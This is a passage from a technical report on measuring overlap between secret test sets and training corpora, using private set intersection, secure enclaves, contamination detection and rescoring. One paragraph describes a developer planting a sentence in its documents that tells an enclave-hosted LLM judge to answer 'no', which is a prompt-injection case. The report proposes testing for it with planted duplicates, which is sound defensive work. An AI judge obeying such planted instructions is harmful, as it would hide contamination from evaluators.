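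*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one protocol for few dimensions and another for many. The table gives results for the largest sets tested, 262,144 points per party, on a simulated 10 Gbps network. Two points matched if they were at most 16 units apart in every dimension.

| Dimensions | Time | Data exchanged | Restriction on each party's points |
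|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 s | 122 MB | Spread out over the grid |
| 4 | 36 s | 372 MB | Spread out over the grid |
| 8 | 380 s | 6.5 GB | Spread out over the grid |
| 16 | 25 s | 1.7 GB | Far apart in every dimension |
| 32 | 53 s | 3.4 GB | Far apart in every dimension |
| 64 | 110 s | 6.8 GB | Far apart in every dimension |

The protocol for many dimensions avoids the grid, but it requires any two of a party's points to be more than twice the matching distance apart in every dimension, which Hao and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely realistic. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires each point to be that far from all the party's other points in only one dimension. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also found that a 2025 protocol leaks information about one party's input.

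Text embeddings cannot meet even this weaker condition. In the Olmo 3 search, 60% to 85% of the candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. For embeddings scaled to length 1, a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of

√(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

Any two texts in the developer's corpus would therefore have to differ by more than 1.26 in at least one dimension. But in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is only about 0.03, so ordinary texts never differ by that much, and two copies of the same web page have identical embeddings. The developer could compress the embeddings to eight dimensions and use the grid, but many unrelated texts would then be close together.

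Without this restriction, the time and data required might be manageable. If Hao and colleagues' results for 64 dimensions scale in proportion, two sets of a billion points would take about five days and 26 terabytes. With 1,000 dimensions, they would take about 11 weeks and 400 terabytes. These are very long extrapolations, since a billion points is nearly 4,000 times the size of the largest sets Hao and colleagues tested, and 33 billion windows is about 126,000 times that size.

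Even a fuzzy PSI protocol that accepted text embeddings would only produce a list of close pairs. A person or a model would still have to read both texts in each pair and decide whether they state the same task, as the judge did for Olmo 3. A language model running in a secure enclave could do this.

### Which copies each method can catch

The table compares an exact lookup of 13-word shingles, PSI on fingerprints of five-word shingles, and an embedding search followed by a judge. The embedding search has no practical cryptographic version for a whole corpus. xDup's comparison catches the same kinds of copy as the fingerprints with fewer errors, but only in small collections. The last column is an estimate because Spiesberger and colleagues did not measure how many duplicates their embedding search missed.

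| Kind of copy | Exact lookup, 13 words | Fingerprint PSI, 5 words | Embedding search and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different capitals, spacing or punctuation | Yes, after normalisation | Yes, after normalisation | Yes |
| One word changed in a 50-word question | Partly, with 66% containment | Yes | Yes |
| Two 25-word sentences swapped | Partly, with 68% containment | Yes | Yes |
| One word changed in every 13 | No | Usually, with some false matches | Usually |
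| Full paraphrase | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Translation | Only unchanged formulas, numbers or code | Only unchanged formulas, numbers or code | Sometimes |
| Different problem with the same solution | No | No | Sometimes |

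## Using a secure enclave instead of a cryptographic protocol

A program has to read both texts to recognise a paraphrase. A secure enclave can do this in private for a whole corpus, which no practical cryptographic protocol can. It runs the program on unencrypted text inside a protected part of the processor that neither party can look into, but both parties have to trust the hardware.

### How an enclave hides the data

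Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that distrust each other can share an enclave. For an evaluator and a developer, the steps would be:

1. The parties agree on a program and publish its source code. They make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file.
2. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Whoever runs the machine can copy the memory but cannot read it.
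3. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the agreed program. These hashes are known as measurements.
4. The chip signs the measurements with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed report is an attestation. It includes a random number that the checking party has just supplied, which proves that the report is new, and a public key for sending encrypted data to this particular enclave.
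5. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also compares the measurements with the ones it gets by compiling the source code itself. It sends its data only if everything matches.
6. The program runs, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

An attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, but as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out, it does not prove that the code is correct. If the agreed program contains a line that sends the test questions to the developer, the enclave will run it. The operating system matters too, because an administrator who could log in after the attestation could change the program.

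Language models need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has built enclave protection into its GPUs since the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a model too large for one GPU can run across several.

### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

The Google pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026 used an enclave with one H100 on Google's own cloud. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its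 own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The parties submitted and approved code through PySyft, software supplied by OpenMined.

Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in this protection. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, so AVERI had to accept the arrangement without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, because doing so requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to place a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, hosted the machine and did part of the checking.

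Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. Independent measurements are broadly similar for large models. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) found that an H100's enclave mode slowed Llama 2 7B by about 1% and BERT, a much smaller model, by about 18%. They also ran Llama 2 under secure two-party computation, and each sample took 230 times as long as without protection. The whole test of 5,153 samples would have required 199 terabytes of traffic.

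An earlier trial used only public material. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the computation.

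### From running a test to searching a corpus

Both trials ran a model on a test set. They show that organisations will put secret assets into an enclave, but neither trial measured overlap by comparing a test set with training data.

The most obvious difference is size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on a machine with one 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas a corpus of 10¹² words takes up about 6 terabytes. Sending the corpus at 10 Gbps is feasible, since it takes about 80 minutes, but the corpus will not fit in the enclave's memory. The enclave has to read it piece by piece from ordinary storage, which the host could tamper with.

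*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) addresses this problem for training data. Its enclave hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes into one value that does not depend on the order of the records. The overhead was below 11% for common operations. An overlap check can read the corpus from start to finish, so the enclave could simply rebuild the Merkle tree as it reads and compare the root with the developer's earlier commitment. This would prove that the program had searched the committed corpus, without the compute-intensive zero-knowledge proofs that a cryptographic protocol would need.

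An exact check needs no index of the corpus, because the enclave can keep the test shingles in memory and look up each corpus shingle as it arrives. With 32 processor cores that each handle ten million shingles a second, a corpus of 10¹² shingles would take less than an hour of computing, compared with about a year of machine time for a Diffie-Hellman protocol.

Reading the whole corpus also protects the test set. If the enclave used an index to fetch only the passages that resemble a question, the host could see which parts of storage it read and guess the question's subject. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) measured this leak for a small private database. An observer who saw which records the program fetched could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. When the program read every record in a fixed order, the figure fell to 5%.

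The program would be easier to trust than the one in the Google pilot. Code for counting shingles or comparing embeddings contains no trade secrets, so both parties could read all of it. They would still have to agree on what the program may release. As with PSI, an evaluator could slip passages from a novel into its test set and learn from the result whether the corpus contains them. But a program that processes plain text can apply rules that a simple PSI protocol cannot. It could reject a test set in which too many items look like extracts from books, or report an item only if the question and answer both match.

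Two developers who want a single similarity figure have less to gain from sharing an enclave. MinHash with PSI-CA already gives them one with a few dozen kilobytes of traffic, and putting both corpora on one machine would expose far more if the protection failed. They could instead use enclaves to prevent cheating. Each developer would run an enclave on its own premises to check its corpus against the commitment, make the sketch from the jointly chosen seed and carry out its side of PSI-CA, so the corpus would never leave the building. But a developer that forged an attestation could still enter a false sketch.

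### Searching for paraphrases inside the enclave

The main reason to use an enclave for a test set is that it can run an embedding search with a language model as judge, as Spiesberger and colleagues did on Olmo 3's training data.

Embedding accounts for most of the cost. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100s, or 16 GPU-days, to embed 260 gigabytes of text. Most developers would have to search far more, since that text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Embedding a hundred times as much text, 26 terabytes, would take about 1,600 GPU-days, or eight days on 200 GPUs. At $3 an hour per H100, that would cost roughly $115,000, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model but large for most evaluators. A smaller embedding model would be cheaper but would probably miss more of the overlap.

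The work is easy to split across GPUs, because each one can embed its own share of the corpus in a separate enclave. Comparing the embeddings adds little computation. With 1,000 numbers per embedding, one H100 could compare 10,000 test questions against 33 billion passages in about an hour. The enclaves only have to keep a running list of the closest passages for each question, not the corpus embeddings. If the developer stores the embeddings anyway, in encrypted form, it can reuse them for the next test set, so most of the computation only has to be done once.

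The judge then checks each question against its candidates. With 500 candidates per question, as in the Olmo 3 search, 10,000 questions produce five million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model in Duddu and He's enclave took 0.26 seconds per query when it handled eight at once. At that rate, checking all the pairs would take about 15 GPU-days. A model that reasons before answering took 8.6 seconds per check, which would bring the total to about 500 GPU-days. The candidates take up only about 4 gigabytes, so the enclave can hold them in memory and the host learns nothing from what the enclave reads.

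Spiesberger and colleagues used two Gemini models as judges. The parties could run these in an enclave only if Google supplied the weights. An open-weight model avoids that requirement but may judge less accurately, so the parties should first measure its errors on hand-labelled public pairs.

### How well models keep secrets

Duddu and He tested something close to a private semantic comparison. In one experiment, each party had a private set of short Wikipedia abstracts, and a language model in an enclave had to name the categories, such as companies or artists, that appeared in every party's set. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 only if the model names all the shared categories and no others.

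They also tried to make the models reveal the private abstracts. As a defence, they trained each model to withhold sensitive details even under attack, and had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that still leaked them. The table gives the results with and without this defence.

| Model | F1 without defence | F1 with defence | Answers that leaked under attack, without defence | Answers that leaked under attack, with defence |
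|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

An F1 of about 0.67 is too low for a check that could discredit a published score. But the models were small, and naming the categories common to several sets is a different task from deciding whether two problems are the same. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a good judge would be on test questions.

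The leakage figures understate the risk to a secret test, where the entire question is sensitive. Duddu and He counted only names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, so they describe the figures as a lower bound. Even with the defence, 2% to 4% of answers to non-hostile queries leaked something.

An overlap check can avoid most of this problem by never releasing model-written text. The judge would answer yes or no for each pair, and the program would release only a count or a list of item numbers. A developer could still try to manipulate the judge by adding a sentence to its own documents that tells the judge to answer "no". This might work, since hostile queries easily controlled the undefended models. The parties could test the judge with planted duplicates that contain such instructions.

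### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

An enclave's security depends on the company that makes the chip, whereas a cryptographic protocol's depends on mathematical problems that researchers have studied for decades. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users of AMD's enclaves have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe, issues authentic certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its firmware. The lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this risk is limited, because every customer gets the same firmware and the operator of a machine can't alter it to target one victim.

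Researchers have found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's enclave products, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists a dozen papers on them. The most serious recent attacks are physical. Two published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets from its enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. An attacker with stolen keys can also forge attestations, so that a program running without protection appears to be in an enclave. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that a real fix requires changing the chip's memory encryption, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root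 secret from an older AMD server chip.

These attacks make it important who hosts the machine. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre could, in principle, read the test questions, and an evaluator that hosts it could read the corpus. A third company's cloud is safer for both. But an ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is, so a dishonest party could run the program in its own office and claim that it ran in the cloud. Sakurai's remedy is for the cloud company to sign a certificate for each chip's unique identifier. The parties then check that the attestation comes from a certified chip, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This helps only if the company guards its machines and does not collude with either party.

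An enclave can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or which memory it uses. Duddu and He make their model produce the same number of tokens every time, because the length of an answer could otherwise reveal how much the sets share. Neither they nor Chantasantitam and colleagues analyze attacks on the hardware's own side channels.

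Verifiers can at least stop accepting a version once someone finds a flaw in it. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype for running AI safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, points out that the measurements make this possible. This protects later comparisons but not a test set that has already leaked, and an evaluator may never learn of the leak.

An enclave also can't verify that its input is complete, so the developer would still need separate evidence that it trained the model on the committed data and nothing else.

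### Keeping the test set private from the start

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by never letting developers see the test. Rajore and colleagues built a platform for this, also called TRUCE, that supports five arrangements. The evaluator can trust the developer and send questions through the developer's online interface, or run the model itself if the weights are public. The two parties can also send the model and the test to a trusted third party or to an enclave. Finally, they can use secure two-party computation, which requires trusting nobody but takes the enormous amount of time and network traffic described above.

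Keeping a test set private ensures that the model has never seen it only if the questions were new, though Rajore and colleagues say that privacy ensures this by design. A private programming exercise, for example, may have hundreds of equivalents on the web. TRUCE prevents future leaks of the test but doesn't measure existing overlap. Finding that overlap requires the corpus. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection methods for most kinds of contamination require either the training corpus or an assumption about how models memorise.

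An evaluator could combine the two approaches by running its private test in one enclave and, if the developer agreed, comparing the same questions with the corpus in a second. Rajore and colleagues also suggest a way to check the quality of a private test without revealing all of it. The evaluator commits to each question separately, and an auditor picks 100 at random to read. If fewer than 95% of the questions were good, the chance that all 100 would pass would be below 0.6%. An enclave can then confirm that the comparison used the same committed questions.

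### Four ways to make the comparison

The simplest alternative to a protocol or enclave is an auditor whom both parties trust with their data. The auditor can run any search on ordinary computers, including an embedding search. Unlike a protocol or enclave, the auditor can also question the developer's staff and look through its records for missing datasets. But the auditor sees both the test and the corpus, and a careless or dishonest one could leak them.

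The table compares the main options. The costs assume corpora of 10¹² shingles and a test set of a million, except for the embedding search, which assumes 26 terabytes of text. All four options depend on the developer supplying its full training data, though an auditor has the best chance of noticing missing data.

| Method | What the parties trust | What they reveal | What it catches | What it costs |
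|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with PSI-CA | The cryptography, and each other to follow the protocol | The number of matching hashes | Overall similarity of two corpora of similar size; useless for a test set | One pass over each corpus and 37 kilobytes of traffic for 500 hashes |
| Exact PSI | The cryptography; some versions also protect against a party that breaks the rules | Which test shingles match, and the sizes of the sets | Passages copied word for word | About 10 terabytes of traffic and a year of machine time, or eight hours on 1,000 machines |
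| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the host of the machine and the agreed program | Only the agreed result, but possibly both datasets if someone breaks the enclave | Exact and edited copies, most paraphrases and some translations | A few hours for exact copies; about 1,600 GPU-days for an embedding search, plus 15 to 500 for the judge |
| Trusted auditor | The auditor's honesty and security | Everything to the auditor; only the agreed result to the other party | The same copies as an enclave, and sometimes missing data | The same computing as an enclave, plus staff time and legal agreements |

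## Reading an overlap figure as evidence about a test score

Suppose a private comparison shows that a developer's corpus contains 400 of the 10,000 questions in a test. If each copy helps a model only with the question it contains, the copies added at most four percentage points to the score, and possibly nothing. They added less than four points if the model would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

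An overlap figure near zero rules out word-for-word copies in the data the developer entered. But training on reworded test questions can also raise a score, even on questions that have no duplicate of their own. A developer can also choose training data to suit a test without copying anything from it. Kim and colleagues selected the 20% of documents in DCLM that best matched the word frequencies of seven tests, and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on them. Its average accuracy on those tests was 4.1 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on randomly chosen documents. When they first removed every document that shared a 13-word run with a test, the gain was still 3.4 points.

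### Corpora drawn from the same web

Two developers' corpora can share a lot of text without either developer copying the other, because most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No developers are known to have published a comparison of their private corpora, so the baseline for overlap without copying has to come from open corpora.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses MinHash to match documents across several open web corpora and reports how much text they share. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, while C4 and FineWeb-2 share only 0.66 billion, although all three come from Common Crawl. Much of CulturaX's text comes from the multilingual version of C4, which probably explains most of the difference. More specialised corpora can share much less text with general ones. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and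 PDFs, 88% of documents had no likely match in the other German corpora compared.

A low figure can also be an artefact. The English part of multilingual C4 is about ten times the size of C4 and comes from a superset of the same crawl data, so C4's documents could make up as much as a tenth of it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that they make up only 0.04%, and suggests differences in formatting as the cause. The study compared whole documents, so one differing character prevented a match. Comparing shingles is less sensitive to small differences, but two developers who get a surprisingly low Jaccard index should still repeat their check on a public sample file.

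A high Jaccard index shows that two corpora have sources in common, but not that one developer copied the other. The developers can learn more by deleting all shingles that appear in agreed public corpora before they make their sketches. For example, suppose two developers have 10¹² shingles each and a Jaccard index of 0.25, and each deletes 8 × 10¹¹ public shingles. If they share 10¹⁰ of the remaining shingles, the new index is 0.03. If they share 10¹¹, it is 0.33, which needs an explanation, though this could be an innocent one, such as a publisher licensing its archive to both.

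### How much of a well-known test the web contains

Public crawls also provide a baseline for test sets. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched three of these crawls for items from 24 tests. They counted an item as matched if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of items matched for seven of the tests.

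| Test | The Pile | DCLM | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

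The SQuAD figures are less alarming than they look, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, which come from Wikipedia, not the questions. The AIME figure amounts to three questions out of 30. But most of the matches are real leaks. When a language model sorted the matched items, 83% of those in DCLM and 58% of those in the 2025 crawl had the correct answer next to the question, in the test's own format. Another 11% and 30%, respectively, had the question without its answer.

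A developer whose corpus contains 28% of MMLU therefore has no more overlap than anyone who trained on DCLM. For a secret test of newly written questions, the baseline overlap is close to zero, so even 1% needs an explanation.

The baseline and the private figure must use the same rule and cover the whole corpus. Kim and colleagues found matches in DCLM for only 0.64% of MMLU items, although their looser rule required just one shared 13-word run. This is probably mainly because they searched a sample of at most a million documents. FracMinHash does not have this problem, because both parties keep the same shingles.

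### How many copies it takes

Whether a leaked question raises a score depends heavily on how often the model saw it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

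The gains came from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to the uncontaminated level. But that level was almost zero, so these models had little mathematical ability for the copies to improve. A more capable model might learn something from a leaked solution that helps it on other problems.

Later training and the way researchers sampled answers also made a difference:

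- **More fresh data.** Training for longer on new text weakened the effect of the copies. Longer training normally makes a model better at predicting the test solutions. With enough copies in the corpus, it made the model worse. For the 34-million-parameter model this took 32 copies, and for a 93-million-parameter model only one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, and worsened them for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten some of the solutions they had memorised.
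- **Random sampling.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. It cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a memorised solution.
- **Longer solutions.** Models were less likely to reproduce long solutions correctly than short ones.

The threshold of 100 copies may not hold for leading models. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the training data for the largest model in the study and about 20% for the smallest. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up less than 0.001%. The results with fresh data suggest such a small share would have less effect, but larger models memorise more readily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may change with scale. Copies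 in fine-tuning data are probably more harmful than the same number in pretraining data, because they make up a larger share of the data at that stage and less fresh text follows them.

The Jaccard index and containment ignore how many times each shingle occurs in the corpus, which is the number that matters most here. The parties can recover some of this information by repeating the comparison with only the shingles that occur at least 10 times in the corpus, and again with those that occur at least 100 times. If the developer trained on a dataset for several passes, it should multiply the counts by the number of passes. Each extra comparison uses one of the evaluator's permitted queries and reveals a little more about the corpus to the evaluator.

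### Rescoring without the matched questions

The standard way to find out whether overlap affected a score is to remove the matched questions and score the model on the rest. An evaluator can do this only if the comparison shows which questions matched, so a total from PSI-CA is not enough.

*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a 654-million-parameter language model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and cars. The paper looked for shared runs of five words or five tokens in the pretraining data and for similar meanings in the fine-tuning data.

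| Test | Score on all questions | Score without matched questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 76.9 | −1.7 |
| BBH | 37.6 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
| C-Eval | 47.3 | 47.0 | −0.3 |
| IFEval | 75.6 | 75.7 | +0.1 |
| CMMLU | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 60.4 | 61.0 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1 | 43.1 | +1.0 |
| MBPP | 45.0 | 47.3 | +2.3 |

Yang, Jiao and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. But five of the eight scores rose after the team removed questions, and seeing a question in advance should not make a model worse at it. The removed questions were probably harder than the rest, at least for MBPP. If so, a leak could have raised the model's score on those questions without making them look unusually easy. The table also omits how many questions the team removed. The GSM8K score fell by 1.7 points, which would require removing at least 7%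 of the test even if the model had answered every removed question correctly.

An evaluator can allow for differences in difficulty by also scoring control models that have not seen the questions. These models should have open training data so that the evaluator can check this. Suppose the model in the opening example gets 81% of the 400 matched questions right and 70% of the other 9,600, a gap of 11 points. Three control models average 74% on the matched questions and 69% on the others, a gap of 5 points. The tested model therefore does 6 points better on the matched questions than their difficulty would suggest, with a 95% margin of about 5 points if the answers are independent. Since the matched questions make up 4% of the test, the extra 6 points add about a quarter of a point to the overall score.

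*CleanScore* (2026) compares models' scores on original and reworded questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the rewording alone produced a gap of about 0.21 in clean models. An auditor without controls could easily have mistaken this gap for contamination.

Even a well-controlled result of zero does not show that the test is sound. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers, warns that people routinely misread an unchanged score as showing this. The researchers therefore also scored each classifier on images from a separate source. Someone evaluating a language model could similarly test it on newly written questions of the same kind.

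### Tests that need only the model

An outsider without access to the corpus can look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models whose training data were at least partly known. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Tossing a coin would give about 50%. Each method failed for a different reason:

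- **LLM Dataset Inference** checks whether a model predicts the suspect text better than similar text it has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on parts of The Pile, where suitable unseen text was available. On OLMo 2, it wrongly reported that three models had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, probably because those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions that served as the unseen text.
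- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** generates its own unseen text with a language model. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, about as many as a typical test provides, the generator produced poor imitations, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With far more text it was right in 23.
- **CoDeC** measures whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident, which can happen if the model has memorised the dataset. It separated training sources from unrelated tests fairly well, but gave almost the same result for the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

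Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. A private comparison could supply part of such a record without making the data public. The evaluator of a secret test can also make the first method more reliable by setting aside some questions at random before anyone uses the test. Those questions are similar to the rest, and if they were new when they were set aside, they are certainly unseen.

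Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that these models' scores can stay inflated while most detection methods do little better than chance.

A finding of "no evidence" may simply mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

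α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e measures how well the detection test separates seen from unseen questions. It is the difference between their average scores on that test, divided by the standard deviation for unseen questions. If e is 0.5, the detection test can reliably detect contamination only above about 16% with 1,000 questions, and above 5% with 10,000. The formula assumes that the average for unseen questions is known precisely. Shihab and colleagues found that it gave unreliable sample sizes for small audits, so an evaluator should use it as a rough guide and simulate the actual detection test.

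### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

A private comparison depends on the data the developer entered, and a behavioural test depends on what the model has memorised. They fail for different reasons, so comparing their results can reveal problems that neither would reveal alone.

| Private overlap | Behavioural test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Contamination found | The model saw the questions and remembers some of them. Rescoring can show whether this raised the score. |
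| High | Nothing found | The copies left little trace, or the test was too weak to detect them. |
| Low | Contamination found | The developer left out data, the model saw reworded questions, or the unseen text was unsuitable. |
| Low | Nothing found | The corpus may be clean, but both methods can miss reworded questions. |

In the running example, 4% of the questions matched. With e = 0.5, a behavioural test on all 10,000 questions can reliably detect overlap only if it affects at least 5% of them, so a negative result would not conflict with the private figure of 4%. If half the questions had matched, the same negative result would suggest that the copies had little effect on the model.

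A low overlap combined with a positive behavioural test deserves the most attention. The evaluator should first check the choice of unseen text, since poor choices caused many of the false alarms that Zarzecki and colleagues found. The strongest evidence of missing data would be a model that completes long, distinctive questions from a secret test word for word when the private comparison found no match for them. Since chance could hardly explain this, the developer would almost certainly have left out data, processed the text differently from the evaluator, or given the model access to the questions during the test.

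Agreement is most convincing when it holds for individual questions. If the model shows signs of memorising the 400 matched questions but not the other 9,600, the private comparison has probably matched the right questions.

### A worked report

A published overlap figure should come with enough detail for a reader to judge it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what the auditors looked for, what access they had, how they checked for false positives, and how much time passed between the test's release and the end of data collection. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) adds that auditors should publish a history of their mistakes, because a broken procedure can produce a result that looks normal.

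The report below is for the running example, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | One named version of the model and a secret test of 10,000 questions |
| Figure | 400 questions matched (4.0%). Of these, 30 still matched when the developer entered only shingles that occur at least 100 times. |
| Interval | The comparison has no sampling error, because it checked every shingle. An auditor read 100 of the matches and judged eight to be stock phrases or quotations, which implies roughly 340 to 384 real matches. |
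| Match rule | 13-word shingles, with a token overlap of at least 0.8 for the question |
| Method | Exact PSI in a version that protects against malicious parties. The evaluator learned which shingles matched. |
| Declared data | All text from pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer could not supply the training data of another company's model that it used to generate synthetic text. |
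| Dates | The evaluator finished the test in March 2026 and first ran it through a company's online interface in April. The developer stopped collecting data in June. |
| Commitments | Both parties published commitments before the first run. Nobody has proved that the developer entered the committed data or trained the model on it. |
| Queries used | Four of an agreed limit of five: one failed run, one with all shingles, and two with shingles that occur at least 10 or 100 times |
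| Errors | In the failed run, the parties used different versions of the program and found no matches. |
| Rescoring | The model scored 70.4% on all questions and 70.0% without the matched ones. Compared with three control models, it did 6 points better than expected on the matched questions, with a margin of 5 points. |
| Behavioural test | No evidence of contamination. The test could reliably detect only a share of 5% or more. |

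A reader can conclude from this report that the data the developer entered contained all or most of the text of roughly 340 to 384 questions, and that those copies probably raised the overall score by less than half a point. Judging by the dates, the leak may have happened through the online interface.

The report does not show that the other 9,600 questions were new to the model, since the model could have seen them reworded or in training data the developer left out of the comparison. It also does not show that the developer leaked the questions on purpose. It does not apply to a later version of the model, which may have trained on different data.

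Two developers who compare their corpora can publish a shorter report. It should give the shingle length, how they chose the seed, any noise they added, and the Jaccard index with its interval, such as 0.25 with a range of 0.22 to 0.28 for 1,000 hashes. It should also give the index after removing public text, because the index for the full corpora cannot by itself support a claim that either developer copied the other.
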